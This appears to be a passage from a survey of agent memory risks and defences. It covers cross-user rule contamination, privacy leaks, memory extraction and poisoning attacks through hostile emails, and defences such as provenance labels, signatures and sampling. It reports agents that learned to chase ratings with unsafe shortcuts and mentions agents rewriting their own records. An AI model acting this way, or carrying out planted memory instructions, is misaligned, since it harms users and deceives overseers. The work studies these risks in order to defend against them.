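There is much more direct evidence of accidental harm when several people share an agent. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store a rule that was right for one user and later apply it to another. They ran each later task with and without the first user's interaction in the shared state, and counted how often that interaction changed the result.

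The researchers tested two kinds of shared state, both with GPT-4o. EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital databases, stores past questions along with the code that answered them. The other agent works in a simulated Slack workspace and sees every user's full conversation history. The researchers wrote 34 reasonable rules and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could complete correctly without the rule. They ran each pair three times.

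In one case, a user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and, for a particular dashboard, wants microbiology cultures included. The agent stores the code. A later user asks only for the five most frequent lab tests and gets a list that includes cultures. In a Slack example, the agent leaves messages containing links out of an activity count because they are usually automated, and the user agrees. When someone else asks for a ranking of users by total messages, the agent leaves out messages with links again.

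The table gives the share of later runs that changed. The last column shows the result when a language model removed user-specific rules from each interaction before the agent stored it.

| Dataset | Meaning of a term | Handling of data | Procedure | All | All, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (hospital) | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| eICU (hospital) | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
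| Slack | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% | 6% |

These rates apply when a later task closely resembles one with a special rule, so they don't estimate how often ordinary users would interfere with each other. GPT-4o is also an old model, and some changes may be chance variation between runs. Still, many of the errors would be hard to notice. On eICU, nearly all failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, whose database is more complicated, the altered code often broke, and 41% of failures produced no answer.

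Cleaning worked well for Slack because the rules existed only as text. For the hospital agent, it removed the sentence that stated the rule but left the code that applied it. The stored record then paired an ordinary question with code written for a special case, with no warning for the next user. A better cleaner could find a rounding rule, which may be a single function call, but a counting procedure can shape the whole query. For such procedures, cleaning lowered the rate only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU.

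Labelling entries with their owner does not reliably prevent the problem either. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents could see other users' preferences, labelled by user, and some acted on them despite an instruction to treat them only as weak hints. The examples involve another user who preferred business-class flights and another who had ordered the same drink hot. The same model judged each suspected case three more times to confirm it, which is a weaker check than independent human review.

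Memories can also be applied in the wrong scope when they all belong to one person. *BenchPreS* tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to third parties, where social or institutional norms may make them inappropriate. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them more often, so training a model to personalise more may worsen the problem. Stored facts can also become outdated, and entries seldom include an expiry date. The agents that kept using a calendar's old field name failed this way, although nobody had given them false information.

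### Private details in the wrong message

An agent can also use a true and current memory in the wrong setting. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this using contextual integrity, a theory that treats a disclosure as a privacy violation if it breaks the norms of its setting. For example, a user's income belongs in a loan application but not in a message to an emergency room about symptoms.

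The researchers created ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and gave models all of a person's facts as saved memories. The models then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as negotiating a lease. GPT-5 played three people with different attitudes to privacy and, as each of them, labelled every fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a task for which they were labelled inappropriate, over all tasks and five drafts of each message. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

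| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The leaks included a message to a landlord with the news that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and a message to a benefits coordinator with the case number of the user's divorce.

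The violation rate is a worst-case measure, so it rises as rare leaks accumulate over many messages. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% with five drafts of each message. The 9.6% figure is more relevant for an agent that drafts each message only once.

Asking GPT-5 to be more careful about privacy reduced violations, but the model's answers became less complete because it also left out facts that the task required. When more inappropriate facts were added to memory and the number of necessary ones stayed the same, violations rose and completeness stayed flat. Letting Qwen3 30B reason before answering was more promising, since it reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

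The benchmark has several weaknesses. The people are fictional, the models used no tools, and GPT-5 was both a labeller and a test subject. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that the results are hard to reproduce because the published data lack many labels. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, although training for helpfulness can counteract this. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after harmless-looking fine-tuning and found them worse at judging which memories to share. For example, one model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

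Extraction by an attacker is a separate problem. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack that uses specially written prompts to make an agent output records from its memory. The targeted agents kept all users' records together, so a successful prompt could reveal other people's data. According to the survey of memory security, the MemLeak study also traces disclosure between users to searches of a shared store. Giving each user a separate store would address both problems, but it would not prevent the leaks in CIMemories, where the facts belong to the user who asked for the message.

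### Past shortcuts as examples

Because agents tend to repeat what they retrieve, experience that looked successful can gradually weaken their caution. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software issues and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful code. With an empty memory, it refused 99.4% of the requests and produced the harmful code for 0.6%. With the saved strategies, it refused 54.4%, produced the harmful code for 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

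This supports DeChant's concern about unpredictability. He had compared recalled episodes to the long lists of examples in a prompt that can override a model's safety training. Here the memories came from legitimate work, so a reviewer looking for dangerous content might have approved them all. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns that memory can appear benign while steering later output. But the main comparison was with an empty memory, so it is unclear whether the agent's experience mattered or any block of programming advice would have had the same effect.

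In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, and then presented a case where it would do harm. For example, a medical agent that had successfully reassured past patients told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model ever chose it. The researchers designed the histories to make the shortcut attractive, so the result does not show how often an agent would build up such a history by itself.

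They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each test used only ten requests, so the timing and size of the drop are uncertain. But if a single episode can have this effect, checking an agent once before deployment will not be enough.

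The accounts-payable agent could learn a bad habit in the same way. It might skip the confirmation call to a supplier, pay quickly and save the supplier's thanks as a sign of success. If a payment made this way turns out weeks later to have gone to the wrong account, the entry still records a success unless someone corrects it.

Telling an agent to treat memories as references and decide independently helps a little. When Shao and colleagues gave the programming agent this instruction, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the histories with tempting shortcuts, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

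### Memory as a tool for oversight

The evidence for DeChant's proposed benefits is also mixed. The auditor needed both the agent's memory and the log of the earlier run to trace the Hallam payment to an email. An agent that writes its own summaries may omit what a supervisor needs. A separate log is therefore safer for monitoring, and memory is more useful for predicting what the agent will read next.

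Gao and colleagues showed, in a test with poisoned entries, that deleting memories changes an agent's behaviour. Making an agent forget something completely is harder, because copies can remain after the original entry is deleted. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) proposes a score for how much information still leaks from each kind of memory, such as summaries, embeddings and caches, after a deletion.

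The agents that passed on goals through shared files did so with the memory interface switched off. DeChant's claim that an operator can easily withhold an agent's past from it is therefore true only if the operator controls every place where the agent can leave a copy. For the accounts-payable agent, those places include its sent emails, its comments on invoices and any spreadsheet it can edit.

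## Isolating memory by user, task and source

The simplest way to isolate memory is to give each user, company or task its own memory store. Isolating memory by source is harder, because a model can turn an outsider's email into a note that looks like the agent's own work.

### Separate stores

Telling a model which memory entries to ignore isolates them only weakly. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, reports a test at the company Arcade.dev in which warning agents that stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. That rate is still far too high for a security control. Leong gave nine open-weight models four security rules, including a ban on emailing any address the user had not provided in the current session, but the attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs.

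A database can enforce the separation between users. The agent's code attaches the user's identity to every read and write, and takes that identity from the login, never from the model's text. If a hostile email causes the model to request another user's notes, the database returns nothing. The same filter has to cover the search index, cached results and files, and it has to run during the search. If the code picks the ten best matches from all users' entries and then removes other people's, there may be none left.

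| Separate stores for each | Keeps out | Still lets in |
|---|---|---|
| Company using the service | Entries from other customers | A colleague's rule that doesn't apply |
| User | Colleagues' rules and preferences | A hostile email in the user's own mailbox |
| Kind of task | A note from sorting mail, when the agent makes payments | Hostile text that the agent reads while making the payment |
| Agent | Another agent's notes and procedures | Anything the agents exchange through files or messages |

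Separating memory by user would have prevented the errors in shared hospital and Slack agents, where one person's special rule changed another's results. It would not have prevented the Hallam payment, because the false email arrived in the mailbox the agent was supposed to read. Separating the memory for mail sorting from the memory for payments would have kept the note about account 9026 out of the payment run. It would also have kept out true information from the mail, such as a supplier's notice that an invoice contains an error.

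Separate memory stores help little if the agent can find the same text elsewhere. Leong also tested a defence that removes the tool for reading stored values, which cut the attack's success rate to zero for eight of the nine models. But in a further experiment with the same defence, models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI found the attacker's original instruction by searching the document collection, and emailed the attacker in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

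### Two rules for derived entries

Protecting memory from a hostile document inside a user's own task requires rules about sources, but agents easily lose track of where information came from. Dash and colleagues describe several reasons. The model receives the user's words, tool results and old notes as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell afterwards which part came from which source. Prompts for summarising a session seldom tell the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. Usually nothing checks a memory entry after the model decides to save it and before it is written to the store.

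The code therefore has to keep each entry's provenance, the record of where it came from and what it was derived from. Information-flow control, an approach from computer security, adds rules about what may happen to data from each source. Give every piece of text $p$ a trust level $I(p)$ and a set of permitted readers $R(p)$. If the model writes an entry $d$ from the inputs $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the entry gets

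$$I(d)=\min_i I(p_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R(d)=\bigcap_i R(p_i)$$

The entry is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input, and only people who may read every input may read it. An action $a$ that requires trust $I_a$ and reveals information to the recipients $Q_a$ runs only if its inputs satisfy

$$\min_i I(p_i)\ge I_a \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_a\subseteq\bigcap_i R(p_i)$$

Suppose the company uses trust level 0 for text from outside, 1 for its internal systems and 2 for facts that an authorised employee has confirmed. It requires level 2 for the account that receives a payment. The false Hallam email then has the following history:

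1. The email arrives with trust 0.
2. The model reads it alongside the company's standing instructions, which have trust 2, and writes "Hallam's new account ends in 9026". The note gets the lower of the two levels, 0.
3. A week later the model combines the note with Hallam's contract, which has trust 2, and writes "Hallam: 30-day terms, account 9026". This summary also gets 0.
4. The payment run reads the summary and requests a payment to 9026. The payment tool requires level 2 and refuses.

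A weaker system would fail at the third step. If the code labelled entries by who wrote them, the summary would get the agent's own trust level, with no sign that half of its content came from a stranger.

The reader sets prevent leaks that the trust rule would allow. Suppose only Hallam and the accounts department may read Hallam's prices, and only a rival supplier and the accounts department may read the rival's. Only the accounts department may then read a summary that compares the two, so the agent can't paste it into an email to Hallam. The trust rule would allow that email if both prices were accurate and confirmed.

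If a supplier really has changed banks, an employee can call the supplier on a number the company already had and record the new account as a new entry with trust 2. The model must not be able to raise trust labels, because an attacker could then get it to do so.

### Keeping the label through a summary

Fides, an earlier system for agents, uses labels of this kind when an agent plans its actions. According to Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, it doesn't carry them over when the model's summary goes into memory. MemLineage is their attempt to do this. It signs every entry, records the entries it came from (its parents) and gives each link a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the new text. Its trust scale runs the other way, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside text, so the rule takes a maximum:

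$$T(c)=\max_{p\,:\,w(p,c)>\tau} T(p)$$

An entry inherits the untrusted label only from parents with a weight above the threshold $\tau$. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link in a chain from an untrusted entry to a new one is above the threshold, the new entry is untrusted too, because each link passes the label on to the next entry.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the weights are. The simplest setting gives weight 1 to everything in the context when the model wrote the entry. This catches every source the code observed but also marks entries that an untrusted text barely influenced. Another setting uses a second model to score each parent. If its scores fall from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22 along a chain of five summaries, then with a threshold of 0.3 the label survives four steps and disappears at the fifth.

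By default, MemLineage trusts a memory entry if no parent above the threshold remains or if the agent saved the entry without recording any parent. This default seems wrong for payments. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without recorded parents. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, that setting blocked one of four harmless tasks. The user in that task had stored a direct reminder to send an email.

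The main experiment ran three scripted attacks, all of which succeeded with no defence. Signatures alone stopped the attack in which an outsider inserted entries, but not the two in which the agent saved the hostile content under its own name. MemLineage stopped all three. Because each attack followed a fixed sequence, the results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often real attacks would succeed. In a test with a live model, gpt-5.3-codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

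### Labels for each argument

A trust rule that covers the whole context blocks too much. The Hallam agent has to read suppliers' emails to do its job, and under such a rule it couldn't pay anybody after reading one. Ouyang and Hou therefore also check the source of each important argument in a tool call, so an untrusted note can stay in the prompt without determining who receives the money. In 13 simulated actions that mixed trusted and untrusted text, a rule for the whole context prevented all the legitimate work. The rule for single arguments blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still let nine of the actions finish.

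Some of those nine worked because MemLineage replaced the attacker's value with one from a trusted source. For Hallam, it would replace 9026 with 4471 from the approved supplier record, and log the rejected source and the one it used. The company might prefer the system to stop and ask, because conflicting account numbers justify a phone call even when the old number is right.

Ouyang and Hou tried this repair on six combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return hostile text. They told the agent to trust payment records in tool results, which made it easy to attack. The attack succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage, and the number of completed tasks rose from two to four. But the trusted replacement values came from the benchmark's answer key, which stood in for an authenticated invoice system. A company without such a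 system would complete fewer tasks.

A payment tool can avoid part of this problem by not accepting account numbers from the model. The model supplies Hallam's supplier number, and the tool looks up the account in the approved record. An attacker would then have to change that record, which the agent should not have permission to do.

### A guarantee from random samples

In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), the code signs each entry with a secret key when the agent writes it, and ignores entries without a valid signature, even if they look legitimate. This cut the success rate of attackers who wrote directly to the database from 93–100% to zero. Signatures alone did nothing against a user who planted false entries through the agent. They would not have stopped the Hallam note either, because the agent wrote it through the normal path and the code would have signed it.

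For such entries, Sharma adds random sampling. The code retrieves 20 candidate entries, draws five at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times, a judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the majority label wins. If one of the 20 entries is hostile, a sample contains it with probability $5/20=0.25$. In the worst case, the model gives the attacker's answer every time it sees the entry, so the attacker wins if at least three of the five samples contain it:

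$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\,0.75^{\,5-i}\approx 0.104$$

The measured rate was 8.0% over 450 trials, just under this bound. In a more realistic test, where the attacker only sent messages and the agent wrote the false entry itself, the attack's success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as hostile entries accumulate. The bound is 40% with two among the 20 and 68% with three. Small stores are also vulnerable. With one hostile entry among 11, the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time. Each question takes ten model calls instead of one, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%.

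This method suits facts that many entries support. Random sampling is as likely to remove true entries as false ones, so if only one of 20 candidates contains Hallam's real account number, most samples will omit it. The judge would need the correct account number to label "the account ends in 9026" as malicious, and if the company can supply that number, the agent doesn't need to get it from memory.

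Sharma also argues that no fixed filter can guarantee safety by looking only at an entry's content, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant entry that makes a false claim. In the Hallam example, "Hallam's account ends in 9026" and "Hallam's account ends in 4471" differ only in four digits, so a filter needs the source or an independent record to tell which one is false.

### Controls at writing, retrieval and action

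A company can check an entry when the agent saves it, retrieves it, or acts on it. Gao and colleagues compared a dozen defences, mostly at the first two points, on ten models. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, at each of the three levels of attack described earlier.

| Defence | One entry | Several entries | Particular situation | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
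| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Consistency check when saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Language model as judge when saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Preference for reliable sources when retrieving | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

The consistency check works well on a single harmful entry, because all the evidence it needs is present when the agent saves the entry, but it does much worse when the harm appears only later. Ranking entries by the reliability of their source barely helps in two of the three columns but works on split attacks, which fail if the agent misses one of the pieces. No type of defence stopped attacks at every stage, and even the combination let through about one case in nine. Accuracy on tasks without an attack stayed close to 94% with every defence except a standard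 filter for improbable wording, which cut it to 61% and stopped few attacks.

Torres and colleagues tested a defence called AM-Sentry, which combines a policy for saving memory entries with a screen for retrieved ones. They also ran two existing prompt-injection detectors on their attack messages. One detected none. The other, which prompts a ChatGPT model to look for injections, caught 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as false statements of fact or polite requests.

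AM-Sentry's middle policy has a language model score each candidate entry from 0 to 1 for usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, identifiable origin $o$ and type $t$, where instructions score 1 and facts score 0. It saves the entry if

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t(1-o)<0.6$$

The policy would save the false Hallam note. Suppose the judge rates the note as essential ($u=1$) but unreliable ($r=0$), and classifies it as contact information ($t=0.1$) from an untrusted email ($o=0.2$). The two results are 0.6 and 0.08, which satisfy both conditions. The second condition can never reject a plain fact, whatever its source, because $t=0$ makes the product zero.

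The strictest policy would do better. Under it, a model judges whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour and rejects the entry if the danger seems high. This policy let through an average of 15% of the hostile entries with three of the four models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, so the defence depends on a capable judge. With the retrieval screen added, the overall attack success rate was below 12% for the three stronger models and 20% for Llama, compared with an average of about 60% without a defence.

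The defence had little effect on ordinary work. For agents using the A-Mem memory system, the similarity between their answers and the reference answers mostly fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Llama also rejected many legitimate entries. An average over a simulated working week does not measure how often the policy rejects a genuine change of bank details, which is what matters to an accounts department. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, and their attackers did not know about the defence.

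*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests memory systems against adaptive attacks, which are harder to defend against. A program rewrites a hostile email for up to 40 rounds, with a separate search for each memory system and defence. The email plants an instruction that makes the assistant forward the user's message to the attacker when the user later mentions a subject such as tax or health. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. Four defences in the memory system cut this to between 0% and 5% in most configurations. The most restrictive, a policy that the researchers describe as provably secure, stopped every attack in all the configurations they tested.

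*PerMIT* (2026) presents a newer defence with machine-checked proofs about memory integrity. It replaces the ordinary memory system with its own reader and a step for confirming entries. Its tests use the Trojan Hippo attacks and start each time with a fresh store, so they measure how well the defence contains a planted entry, but not in a store that has built up over months of real use.

For the accounts-payable agent, the check at the payment tool is the most important because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. It blocks 9026 whether the number came from a thief, an outdated note or a mistake by the model. But it protects only the actions the company has thought to restrict. Checks when memory is written and retrieved are less certain, but they also cover the rest of the agent's work, such as the advice it gives and the emails it drafts.

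### Repairing a store

Once the company knows that the Hallam email was false, it has to clean the memory store. The first step is quarantine: the code stops the agent from retrieving the suspect entries but keeps them for the auditor. The second is to find everything that descends from the false note by following the recorded links from each entry to those derived from it. Four entries might look like this:

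| Entry | Derived from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallam's new account ends in 9026" | The false email | Withdraw |
| "Paid Hallam €18,400 to the account ending in 9026" | The false note and the invoice | Keep as a record, add that the account was fraudulent, and bar it as a source of bank details |
| "Hallam: 30-day terms, account 9026" | The false note and the contract | Rebuild from the contract alone |
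| "Hallam's office is closed on Fridays" | A genuine phone call | Keep |

Deleting every entry derived from the false note is simple but would remove the payment terms and the only entry about the payment. Restoring the whole store to its state before the email would also lose the opening hours and three weeks of notes about other suppliers. A better method is to restore that old version and then add back each later entry that doesn't depend on the false note. This requires old versions of the store, which the company may have had to export before the service deleted them.

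The result depends on how well the agent recorded its sources. If the code counts everything in the context as a parent, a false note may have hundreds of descendants, most of which merely appeared in the same task. If the code uses estimated weights, it may miss an entry that contains 9026. The company should also search the store for the number and rerun the Hallam task against the cleaned store with a dummy bank. If the agent still produces 9026, a copy has survived somewhere.

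A memory system should record deletions. When an entry is deleted, MemLineage adds a marker with its identifier and the reason for the deletion, and keeps the original entry's fingerprint in its log, so nobody can erase an entry unnoticed.

Changing the secret key of a signed store is a cruder way to clean it, because this invalidates every older entry at once. Sharma recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days as a precaution, but the agent then loses its whole history unless someone checks the old entries and re-signs the good ones.

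### Who may change a memory

Repair assumes that somebody has the right to edit the store. DeChant proposed four principles for this in 2025:

1. People should be able to interpret the agent's memories.
2. Users should be able to add and delete them.
3. Memories should be in a format that people can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit them.

Under DeChant's first principle, people should be able to read an agent's memories, search them in ordinary language, ask whether the agent has ever done a certain thing, and ask how one episode differed from others. The second would also let users add episodes the agent never experienced, for instance as warnings about actions to avoid. Detachable memories make deletion reliable, since nobody yet knows how to remove a fact cleanly from a model's weights.

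DeChant's fourth principle is meant to keep an agent from improving its record instead of its work. If training rewards an agent for results it reports from memory, changing the memory may be easier than getting better results. Many current agents violate this principle because they edit and merge their own notes.

DeChant acknowledges that the second and fourth principles partly conflict. A memory that users can change freely is no longer a reliable record of what happened, even if the agent never changes it. The office manager could delete the note about 9026 after the payment, perhaps only to prevent another mistake, and the auditor would find no trace of the cause. But if nobody could change the memory, the agent would go on reading the false account number.

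The company can resolve most of this by keeping two records. The first is a log of what happened, which only the agent's code can write to, and only by adding entries. The second is a working memory that holds what the agent will read next, and users can correct it. The agent may propose a change, but the code saves it as a new version with the name of whoever made it and keeps the old version. A right to erasure can still require changes to the log, but a deletion marker at least shows the auditor that something is missing.

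### What isolation costs

Any barrier that keeps bad entries out of a task can also block useful ones. Agents often do better when they can retrieve their past runs, as in the household, shopping and science tasks described earlier. If a company gives each of ten departments a separate memory store, it may have to teach its agent ten times that Hallam's invoices list the tax on a second page.

How much useful work a defence prevents depends on how selectively it blocks memory. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, withholding all stored entries stopped the three attacks but also prevented all four harmless tasks, while MemLineage stopped the attacks and allowed the four tasks to be completed. Das and colleagues also found that how much a defence disrupted ordinary tasks varied widely with the type of task. They report which types each defence breaks, because an average can hide the loss of the one function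 a user needs.

Companies can recover some of the benefit by sharing selected entries. According to AAIF, each agent at the software company Terzo publishes a fixed set of decisions and facts for the others and keeps its database private. The accounts department could similarly share a procedure for reading Hallam's invoices, without the account number, after an employee has checked it.
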